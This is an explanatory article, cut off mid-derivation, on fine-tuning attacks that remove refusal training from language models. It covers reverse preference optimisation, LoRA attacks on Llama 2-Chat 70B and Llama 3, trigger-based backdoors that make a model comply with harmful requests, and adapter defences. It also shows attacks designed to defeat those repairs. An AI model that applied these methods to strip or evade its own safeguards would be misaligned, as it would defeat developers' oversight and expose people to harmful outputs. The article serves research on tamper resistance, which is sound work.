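# Reverse preference optimisation and adapter fine-tuning as attacks on the safety training of language models

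## How safety training works and how further training can undo it

Large language models refuse many requests for harmful material because their developers trained them to. The refusals depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who can train the model further can adjust those numbers again. Researchers call deliberately undoing refusals this way a fine-tuning attack. Reverse preference optimisation and adapter fine-tuning are two ways to carry one out. Preference optimisation is a standard method of teaching a model which of two responses is better. The reverse version swaps the labels, so the harmful response counts as better than the refusal. Adapter fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, which lowers the cost. An attacker can also combine the two methods.

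A safety-aligned model is a language model trained to refuse harmful requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and train further. Tampering means changing a model's weights or its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) in a way that weakens its safeguards. Tamper resistance is how well the safeguards survive such changes while the model stays useful.

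### From pretraining to refusal

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text and has no consistent tendency to decline requests.

Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts, write or generate the responses they want, and adjust the weights so that those responses become more probable. Some of the prompts are harmful requests, and the response paired with each of these is a refusal. Training minimises the following quantity, called the loss:

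$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $D$ for the training set, in which each example has a prompt $x$ and a desired response $y$. The response has $|y|$ tokens; $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The model assigns $y_t$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, given the prompt and the preceding tokens, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the examples. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the least likely tokens influence training most. The formula has no term for safety, so minimising the loss makes $y$ more probable whether it is a refusal or a harmful answer.

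Preference training usually follows. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early version, used for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. After SFT, the developers trained a second model to score responses by predicting which ones people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to raise the first model's scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the scoring model. It trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes how the developers of OLMo 2, a family of openly documented models, built their pairs. They sampled responses from 20 outside models and from OLMo 2 itself, then had GPT-4o score each for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. They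 used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and drew the dispreferred one from the rest.

Safety examples can be a small part of this training, yet their effect on behaviour is large. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the recipe of the later OLMo 3, with 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, a dataset in the recipe's safety category, supplies about 11,000 of the examples and 2,200 of the pairs. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 at each stage of its training, with another language model judging the answers. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time and the SFT model 3.0%. DPO then raised the rate, and reinforcement learning brought it back only to 3.9%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the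 rate was 4.8% for the SFT model and 9.8% for the final model. In this model family, SFT produced the refusals and the later stages removed some of them, even without an attack.

The largest developers no longer teach models simply to answer or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. SFT teaches the model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward for each response to a safety-related prompt is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, both between 0 and 1, so a fully unsafe response gets a reward of zero however helpful it is. The model may therefore give a general answer without operational detail where its predecessor, o3, would have either refused or complied in full.

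### What refusal training leaves in place

A model that declines to explain something may still have the information. Much of the evidence for this comes from 2024, on models that are now old. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-aligned versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models. The two versions differed mostly in the probabilities they gave to the first few tokens of a response. The paper also tested the base models, which had received no safety training, by forcing each response to begin with the words of a refusal. With the most effective opening, the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma 7B. The models had already learned in pretraining that text beginning with an apology and a refusal seldom continues with instructions. Safety training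 can therefore appear to succeed by making a refusal the likely opening, while changing little about what the model would write after a different one.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data and the reward. People who write SFT examples do not write responses that start to comply and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for responses it generates itself, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings that would be penalised.

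The same account explains why SFT on harmful examples works so fast. A safety-aligned model gives a very low probability to a compliant opening, so the loss is high at those tokens and the first updates mainly change the model's predictions there. When the researchers fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on harmful examples, the share of harmful test requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six updates.

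Shallowness may explain only part of the problem, since deeper safety training does not fully fix it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to return to a refusal even after a harmful opening. When attackers supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, this training cut their success rate from 57.0% to 4.5%. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke the more deeply trained model's safety, though in several cases less completely than the original model's.

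Studies of models' internals point to the same conclusion, though they disagree on some details. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT2-medium, a small and by then outdated model, produce less toxic text. They found that the capabilities from pretraining were "not removed, but rather bypassed", and could switch the toxic behaviour back on. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) argues that their explanation of the bypass, based on a few components of the network, is incomplete, but agrees that fine-tuning makes small, targeted changes and leaves most pretrained capabilities intact. A model that has lost its refusals may likewise still represent internally that a request is harmful, according to research reviewed in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), so a fall in refusals does not show that the model can no longer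 tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The most direct demonstration comes from gpt-oss, a newer and much more capable open-weight model that OpenAI tested before release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that further training brought its refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% while its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions, held up. They distinguish this from adding dangerous capability, for which they trained the model on biology and cybersecurity tasks. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a proposed general explanation, that safety training obscures harmful capabilities without removing the underlying information. This explanation applies to refusals and does not cover a model that never learned the hazardous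 material.

### The objective and the weights

Studies of these attacks often use "full supervised fine-tuning" as the baseline. "Supervised" describes the training objective, meaning what the loss rewards, while "full" is short for full-parameter fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) changes only a small set of weights, usually in an added adapter. The most common PEFT method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. The choice of objective is independent of the choice of which weights to train.

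| Training objective | Every weight may change | Only an adapter changes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised: raise the probability of given responses | Full-parameter SFT | SFT with LoRA |
| Preference-based: raise one response relative to another | Full-parameter DPO or reverse DPO | DPO or reverse DPO with LoRA |

Reverse DPO belongs in the bottom row whichever weights it trains. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which needs no reference model, also belongs there, but it partly fits the row above because it adds a preference term to an ordinary SFT loss. The reinforcement learning that Wallace and colleagues applied to gpt-oss fits neither row, because it rewarded whole responses for complying and used neither fixed target responses nor pairs.

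An experimenter who compares reverse DPO through an adapter with full-parameter SFT changes both the training objective and the set of weights being trained, and so cannot tell which caused a difference in results. When researchers hold the objective fixed, the choice of weights can matter very little. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran harmful fine-tuning on 21 open-weight models, using both full-parameter training and LoRA adapters. For each model, they kept the strongest result that left its general abilities largely intact. On StrongREJECT, which scores how fully and usefully a response complies with a harmful request from 0 to 1, full-parameter fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81.

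### Who does the training

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by their access. Two of its cases cover most attacks on refusals. In the first, the attacker has the model's weights, as does anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. In the second, the attacker is a customer of a company that keeps its weights private but sells fine-tuning. The customer uploads training data, the company runs the training, and the customer can then query the resulting model. According to *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), earlier studies had established that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples removes refusals in both open and closed models, including when the training uses LoRA or is done through a fine-tuning service.

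Someone who has a model's weights chooses the training data, the objective and which weights to train, and nobody else sees the process. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that once the weights are released, the company cannot add further protections or revoke access. The operator of a fine-tuning service has much more control, because every step of the training runs on its own machines.

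Hossain and colleagues divide defences by when they act. Alignment-stage defences change the safety training itself, before release, to make it harder for later training to undo. Fine-tuning-stage defences change how the later training runs, for instance by mixing in safety examples or altering the loss. Post-tuning defences repair the model afterwards. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can use all three. The developer of an open-weight model can rely only on the first, because it cannot make people who download the model apply the others.

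A provider that controls fine-tuning can limit the damage to safety training. Qi and colleagues changed the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss to keep the probabilities of the first few tokens close to those of the safety-aligned model. After training on harmful examples, the chat version of Llama 2 7B answered 4.6% of harmful test requests, against 88.9% with the ordinary loss. The constraint reduced performance only slightly on most harmless customer tasks. Llama 2 scored 50.1 on a dialogue-summarising task with the constraint and 51.7 without it, although the drop was larger on a set of school mathematics problems, from 41.7 to 37.4. An attacker with the weights would avoid the constraint by using the ordinary loss. Repair methods have the same limitation. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying a pattern associated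 with refusal from the original model into the weights of the fine-tuned one. This helps an operator who wants the refusals back, but an attacker would not apply it.

A provider that controls the fine-tuning service can still fail to keep out harmful training data. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier attacks in which customers got such data past the provider's moderation by disguising it or mixing a little of it into harmless data.

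Safeguards can also weaken when the customer means no harm. In tests by Qi and colleagues, ordinary training on the dialogue-summarising task raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 7B answered from 1.5% to 23.4%, but raised a Gemma model's share only from 1.8% to 2.0%. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found similar variation between more recent models fine-tuned with LoRA. Harmless data alone removed the safeguards of four models that had learned them from probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. One of these models rose from 0.09 to 0.83 on StrongREJECT. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had conventional refusal training, stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. The way a model acquired its safeguards evidently affects how easily harmless training removes them.

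### Measuring harm and remaining capability

The simplest measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Qi and colleagues, for example, used 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge whether each response was harmful. The rate depends on which text the judge scores. A reasoning model may give harmful help in its visible reasoning and then refuse in its final answer, so Latif and colleagues score the two separately. If a model, like GPT-5, gives a general answer but withholds the operational detail, its response is hard to count as either an answer or a refusal.

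Counting every response that lacks a refusal as a success is worse. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, studied jailbreaks, prompts worded to get past a model's refusals, and had people rate 1,361 responses for how far the jailbreak had worked. On a scale from 0 to 1, a program that searched for refusal phrases overrated the jailbreaks by 0.48 on average. Many of the responses it counted as successes were vague or incoherent. Their own benchmark has 313 forbidden prompts in six categories and scores each response as follows:

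$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A judge model rates how specific and how convincing the response is, and the benchmark rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. A refusal therefore scores 0, as does a willing response with no content. A willing response rated 0.5 for specificity and 0.25 for convincingness scores 0.375, the average of the two. The method's average error against the human ratings was 0.01.

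Souly and colleagues also found out why the older counts were so high. They tested the jailbreak prompts on Dolphin, a model whose makers had already removed its safety training, so that refusals could not affect the results. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. GPT-4o also did worse on ordinary exam questions when the researchers reworded them in the same ways.

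Training can do similar damage to the weights. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the full-parameter attack that gave the highest StrongREJECT score on Qwen3-8B, with no other condition, the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, dropped from 59% to 18%. Such a model will answer anything, and its answers may read as specific and convincing, but they would be little help with a difficult task. Hossain and colleagues therefore count tampering as successful only if the model complies more often and keeps most of its general abilities. Their main comparison excludes any attack that lowers the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth of its original value.

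MMLU-Pro is a stand-in for the abilities an attacker would want. In the TamperBench experiments, it tracked other tests fairly well. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by 10% or more, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by that much in 79% to 89% of cases. However, MMLU-Pro does not measure the hazardous skill itself, and refusals interfere with testing that skill directly. The released version of gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one set of biological questions because, as Wallace and colleagues explain, it refused to answer them. Such a score does not show what the model could do once the refusals were removed.

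## Adapter fine-tuning of Llama 2-Chat 70B

Llama 2 70B was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it in 2023, and Meta had put a great deal of work into making the chat version refuse harmful requests. *Llama 2* (2023) describes that work. After supervised fine-tuning, Meta trained a reward model specifically for safety and used it in reinforcement learning. It also put a safety instruction in front of prompts, collected the resulting safer answers, and trained the model to give those answers without the instruction.

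In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) set out to show that an attacker with the weights and a small budget could undo most of Meta's safety training. They noted that Meta had documented this training in detail but had not discussed this threat. They trained only a LoRA adapter, using SFT on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They attacked the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The work used one GPU, the type of processor used for training language models, and cost less than $200, including generating the training data.

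| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on RefusalBench (783 prompts) | 744 (95%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| Refusals on AdvBench (520 prompts) | almost all | 5 (1.0%) |
| MMLU score | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| HellaSwag score | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Lermen and colleagues found that AdvBench, an existing set of 520 harmful instructions, was repetitive and had too few requests about large-scale dangers such as biological weapons. In 24 of its prompts, the request was a slightly reworded version of how to make a bomb. They therefore built RefusalBench, whose seven categories include hacking, harassment and misinformation. After the training, they added 103 prompts about copyright, a subject missing from the training data. The model refused 1.9% of all 886 prompts, including only about 12 of the copyright requests. This is weak evidence that the attack generalised, because many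 of the copyright requests were fairly harmless.

The attack also worked much better than a simple jailbreak. With the same jailbreak added to each AdvBench prompt, the original Llama 2 chat models still refused 35% to 55% of the time, while the fine-tuned 7B and 70B models never refused.

The refusal counts come mostly from a program that searched for common refusal phrases, the kind of measure that Souly and colleagues later found unreliable. For the 70B model on RefusalBench, a person also read every response and added the refusals the program had missed. Neither check measured how useful the answers were. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage. The scores show that the training did not damage the model's general abilities, but neither test includes a harmful task. Mixtral's scores fell slightly,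 from 0.683 to 0.676 on MMLU and from 0.859 to 0.853 on HellaSwag.

Lermen and colleagues kept the fine-tuned weights, the dataset and the exact method private. They recommended that developers assess the risk of fine-tuning before releasing a model. They also suggested DPO as another possible attack for future research to study.

In *Badllama 3*, a follow-up published a year later, Volkov (2024) reported removing the safety training from Llama 3 8B in one minute and from Llama 3 70B in 30 minutes on a single GPU, with little loss on standard benchmarks. An attacker could then share an adapter file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone could attach to their own copy of the model. Volkov left a measurement of answer quality to a later version.

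Both attacks are old, and the models they targeted are long out of date. The attacks' main finding has held up on newer models, including those that Hossain and colleagues attacked with LoRA.

### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. A matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns takes a list of $k$ numbers, $x$, and produces a list of $d$ numbers, $h = Wx$. LoRA leaves $W$ frozen and adds a second path beside it:

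$$h = Wx + BAx$$

The matrix $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns. The number $r$, called the rank, is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training begins with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so $BA$ is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before. Each training step then adjusts $A$ and $B$ only. (Many versions also multiply $BA$ by a fixed scaling factor.)

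The rank $r$ limits what the adapter can do. $A$ reduces the $k$ input numbers to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those into an adjustment to the output. Every adjustment is therefore a weighted sum of the $r$ columns of $B$, however long the training lasts.

Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and a rank of 8, chosen here only for the arithmetic:

$$\text{entries in } W: \quad 4096 \times 4096 = 16{,}777{,}216$$

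$$\text{entries in } A \text{ and } B: \quad 8 \times 4096 + 4096 \times 8 = 65{,}536$$

LoRA trains about 0.4% of the weights in this matrix that full-parameter fine-tuning would. At rank 1 it would train 8,192 weights, or about 0.05%. Training needs extra memory for every weight it adjusts, so LoRA saves a lot of memory. Lermen and colleagues reduced memory use further by storing the frozen weights at lower precision, a combination known as QLoRA.

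After training, the user can keep the adapter as a separate file or merge it. Merging means multiplying $B$ by $A$, which gives a matrix of the same shape as $W$, and adding the two:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The merged model is the same size as the original and runs at the same speed. Training adjusted only 65,536 numbers, which limits the number of independent ways the update can change $W$, but merging can still alter all 16,777,216 entries of the matrix.

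### Why a small update can be enough

Refusing is a simple behaviour compared with everything else a model can do. If refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a response, as Qi and colleagues found in older models, an attacker only has to make a different opening more likely.

Research on activations suggests that the change could be very small indeed. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, review earlier work which found that a single direction, or a few, in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. A direction here is a fixed pattern of values across the list of activations, which can be present to a greater or lesser degree. An update of rank 1 has a form well suited to changing such a pattern. $A$ is then a single row, $a^\top$, and $B$ a single column, $b$:

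$$BAx = b\,(a^\top x)$$

The number $a^\top x$ measures how strongly the input contains the pattern $a$, and the adapter adds the pattern $b$ to the output in proportion to that number. In principle, an adapter could therefore make refusal less likely when the input shows signs of a harmful request, while barely affecting the answer to a question about history.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman used LoRA to add safety training rather than remove it. Reasoning training often weakens refusals, and restoring them with full-parameter SFT tends to make the model worse at reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman took three open-weight versions of Qwen and Llama that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and trained each on harmful requests paired with refusals, once with full-parameter SFT and once with LoRA. Both methods made the models about equally safe. Full-parameter training lowered their scores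 on mathematics, science and coding problems, while LoRA kept them close to the original. Rank 1 was enough in tests on the 14-billion-parameter model.

Full-parameter training also changed the same model more than necessary. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that the stable rank of the update, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the change, was between 40 and 100 in most layers, although a single direction per matrix could produce similar safety.

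They explain the difference with a simplified mathematical model in which a linear system has learned an old task and then trains on a new one. Let $C$ be the error of a system that has learned nothing about a task and always outputs zero. Full-parameter training learns the new task perfectly, but its error on the old one rises to at least $C$. With LoRA at rank $r$, the errors satisfy:

$$\text{error on the new task} \ge C\left(1 - \frac{r}{D_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

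$$\text{error on the old task} \lesssim C\,\frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{D_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{new}}$ and $D_{\text{old}}$ are the stable ranks of the two tasks, and $r_{\text{new}}$ is the rank needed to represent the new task exactly. The second result holds only when $r \ge r_{\text{new}}$. Suppose refusing needs one direction and the adapter has rank 8, seven more than it needs. The error on the old ability is then at most about 7% of $C$ if that ability has a stable rank of 100, but the limit rises to 70% of $C$, which is little protection, if the stable rank is 10. LoRA should therefore work best when the new behaviour is simple and the ability worth keeping is complex.

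This would explain why Llama 2-Chat kept its benchmark scores after losing its refusals, but the mathematics assumes that the two tasks use entirely separate directions, which real tasks may not. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found that LoRA gave a poor trade-off when they added safety to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which had no reasoning training. They suggest that following instructions is a simpler ability than reasoning and so easier to damage. The model's size could also be the reason, since it was much smaller than the others. Llama 2-Chat had no reasoning training either, yet LoRA removed its refusals without lowering its scores.

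### Where the damage sits

A rank-1 update can add refusals, but attacks may not remove them as simply. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (October 2026) examines the attacks themselves, applying LoRA to six safety-aligned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Yi families. Before the attack, each model refused at least 91% of the AdvBench prompts tested. After training on 100 harmful examples, none refused more than 6%.

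The researchers first checked whether the damaged models still represented harmful and harmless requests differently. They trained a simple classifier on the original model's activations and applied it unchanged to the damaged model. It scored between 0.75 and 0.995, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Scores for base models with no safety training were almost as high as for their safety-aligned versions, which suggests that the distinction comes from pretraining. The attack leaves much of this distinction in place but breaks its connection to refusal.

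The researchers then tested whether a few directions in the adapter's update were responsible for the loss of refusals. Any update to a matrix can be split into independent directions, which can be ranked by how much of the change each accounts for. In four models, they removed the two largest directions from the update, and the refusal rate returned to between 76% and 100% wherever the attack had worked. When they removed two random directions instead, the rate never exceeded 26%. The random directions accounted for less of the update, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but the result fits the low-rank explanation well.

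The repair became less effective when the attack changed, and one version of the attack defeated it completely. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the top two directions at first restored 99% of the original refusal rate. Two ordinary changes to the training, neither designed to defeat the repair, reduced that to 74% and 35%. The researchers then simulated an attacker who knew about the repair by training the adapter to spread its change more evenly. The top two directions accounted for about 15% of the update's squared size, compared with about 60% in an ordinary attack, and removing them restored no refusals. Although a few directions are sometimes enough to remove refusals, an attack does not have to rely on them.

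The attack could also do its damage in different layers. The researchers replaced the damaged model's activations at one layer with those of the original model. Doing this at early layers had little effect, but past a certain layer refusals returned abruptly. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the change came at about the middle. This suggested that the layers up to that point were the ones to protect, so the researchers repeated the attack with those layers frozen. Refusals still fell to 4% or less in all six models. In Llama, the point of recovery had moved up to layers 27 and 28, which the attacker could still change.

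With freezing, Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, rated fewer answers from each of the six models unsafe, and some answers included legal or ethical warnings without refusing. Refusals again fell to 1% or less when the researchers repeated the test on Llama with full-parameter training instead of adapters.

Given these results, it seems more likely that many different small changes can each stop a model from refusing, and that training finds whichever is available. If refusal depended on one fragile component, protecting that component should have preserved refusal. LoRA works because any one of these changes is enough. Lermen and colleagues had hoped that future techniques might at least guarantee a model's safety against LoRA up to a certain rank. Such a guarantee would have to cover all of these changes, and an attacker could still choose a higher rank.

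### Backdoors and poisoned data

A low rank also leaves a model less room to learn something unwanted. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* that whether this protects the model depends on the attack. They compared LoRA with full-parameter training under two kinds of attack that corrupt the training data. In a backdoor attack, someone adds examples that teach the model to misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual string of characters. In untargeted poisoning, the corrupted examples make the model worse in general, for instance by giving wrong labels at random.

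Their argument starts from the adapter's two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$. $B$ is zero at the beginning of training, so the first updates depend on the input only through the $r$ values that $A$ computes from it. With 4,096 inputs and a rank of 8, the adapter ignores 4,088 independent directions. A backdoor works best if the model can learn the trigger separately from everything else, which is harder with so few directions available. Untargeted poisoning, by contrast, does the most harm when the bad examples move the weights along the same directions as the good ones, and a low rank makes this overlap more likely.

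The experiments matched the theory. LoRA was up to 30% better than full-parameter training at resisting backdoors on some tasks and worse at resisting flipped labels. Raising the rank reversed both effects. However, the main tests used BERT-large, an older text-classification model, on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. They measured accuracy and did not test refusals.

Evidence on whether LoRA resists backdoors is mixed for models that generate text. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model run a malicious script when it saw a trigger phrase. LoRA failed on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, while full-parameter training succeeded every time when half the training data was poisoned. The original study had succeeded with LoRA-type methods on models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, so LoRA may have failed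 partly because the models were small. But Li and colleagues also used QLoRA to successfully plant a backdoor against refusals. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters complied with 82% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that lacked it. For a similar Qwen model, the figures were 56% and zero. LoRA's resistance to backdoors offers little reassurance if the hidden behaviour is as easy to learn as not refusing.

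The finding on untargeted poisoning has a closer parallel in safety research. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found that models for images and text were less safe after LoRA than after full-parameter training on the same data, which included a small number of harmful examples. When the researchers removed those examples, the two methods gave similar results. This is an old study of a different type of model, and an attacker who trains only on harmful data doesn't need this advantage. The difference matters more to a company whose customers upload training data that nobody has fully checked.

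### Adapters that try to preserve safety

A company that runs the training can choose the adapter, and several research groups have designed adapters that are meant to preserve refusals. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, compared a model's internal features before and after LoRA training and then built a safeguard into the adapter. The survey by Li and colleagues, a different group, explains how it works. Ordinary LoRA training changes how the model represents harmful prompts, because the updates for a customer's task overlap with the parts of the weights that matter for safety. Before the customer's training begins, SaLoRA uses a small set of harmful prompts and safe responses to identify the features to protect. A fixed module then restricts the adapter to changes at right angles to those features. The adapter takes up twice as much storage as an ordinary one but adds almost no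 computation when the model runs. Li, Si and colleagues report that SaLoRA did better than other adapter methods on a range of tasks.

Other methods correct the adapter after training. *Safe LoRA* (2024) compares the weights of a safety-aligned model with those of its base model:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

The difference $V$ shows roughly which way safety training moved the weights. Safe LoRA compares each layer of the adapter with $V$ and, where their directions differ greatly, keeps only the part of the update that agrees with $V$. In one test, training on purely harmful data raised the model's harmfulness score to 4.66, and Safe LoRA lowered it to 0.003 below its original value. Safe LoRA also did little harm to ordinary performance. Training on a harmless dialogue-summarising task raised Llama 2's score from 34% to around 50%, or to 49% with Safe LoRA. *CSULoRA* (2026)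 also uses $V$ and keeps the part of the update that agrees with safety training, but it gradually weakens the rest instead of removing it.

These methods assume that an attack will use the features or directions they protect. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* gives reason to doubt this. It compared a correction modelled on Safe LoRA with simply shrinking the whole update by a matching amount. The correction worked better against ordinary attacks, but it did no better than shrinking against two attacks designed with a defence in mind, so knowing the direction of safety training added nothing in those cases. In experiments for their survey, Li and colleagues also found that defences built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks at another, and that results varied with the model.

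A constrained adapter can still be useful to a provider when a customer's data contains a few harmful examples by mistake. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* found that when 5% of the examples in an otherwise harmless dataset were harmful, freezing the lower layers of Llama 3.1 8B kept its refusal rate between 74% and 92%, and the model still learned the task. When 15% were harmful, the refusal rate fell to between 8% and 14%, so a customer who wants to remove the refusals can upload more harmful examples.

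The benefit may also shrink as customers ask for more demanding training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that methods that restrict updates, such as Safe LoRA, are often ineffective for teaching a model to reason, because this requires longer training and larger changes to the weights. They recommend that the provider add refusals afterwards with its own LoRA adapter.

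## Reverse DPO on Llama 2 and Baichuan 2

Lermen and colleagues had left DPO as an attack for others to study, and Yi, Ye and colleagues (2024) studied it in *On the Vulnerability of Safety Alignment in Open-Access LLMs*. They introduced the name reverse preference optimisation and compared one form of it, reverse DPO, with SFT on the same harmful answers. They attacked the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and of Baichuan 2, a model family from the Chinese company Baichuan. SFT removed most refusals from all four models. Reverse DPO removed most refusals from the two Baichuan models but very few from the two Llama models.

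The study is dated, since its models are from 2023, but it is still a useful comparison of SFT and reverse DPO because so much was the same for both. Both methods trained on the same harmful questions and answers. Reverse DPO also needs a response to treat as worse for each question, and the researchers used each model's own refusals. They state that they used LoRA for SFT to avoid damaging the model's other abilities. Their description of the training setup covers both methods and mentions only LoRA, so reverse DPO very probably trained an adapter too. The study therefore compares two training objectives and does not test whether full-parameter training is stronger than training an adapter.

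### The DPO loss

DPO comes from the same idea as reinforcement learning from human feedback, that a model should earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. Let $R(x,y)$ be the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the frozen reference model. The model that makes the best trade-off gives each response the probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

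The number $\beta$ sets how costly it is to move away from the reference model, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

A trained model therefore implies a reward for every response, namely $\beta$ times the amount by which training has raised the response's log-probability, plus a term that is the same for all responses to that prompt. A standard model of human choice, the Bradley-Terry model, puts the chance that a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ at $\sigma(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ turns any number into a probability. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel in the subtraction, which leaves the DPO loss:

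$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma(m)\right], \qquad m = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]$$

The margin $m$ is 0 when training begins, because the model and the reference model are identical. The loss is therefore $\log 2$, or about 0.69, for every pair, whether the preferred response is likely or almost impossible under the reference model. After that, the loss depends only on how far the probabilities of the two responses have moved from their starting values.

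Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, write out the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights. For a single pair, it is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right]$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales the gradient. It starts at 0.5 and approaches zero as the margin $m$ grows, so a pair has little further effect once DPO has moved its two responses far enough apart.

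### Swapping the labels

Let $y_r$ be a refusal and $y_h$ a harmful answer, and let $m$ now be the margin in favour of the refusal. Ordinary safety training with DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$. Reverse DPO exchanges the two responses, which changes the sign of the margin, and minimises $-\log\sigma(-m)$. With $G = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_h \mid x)$, the gradients are:

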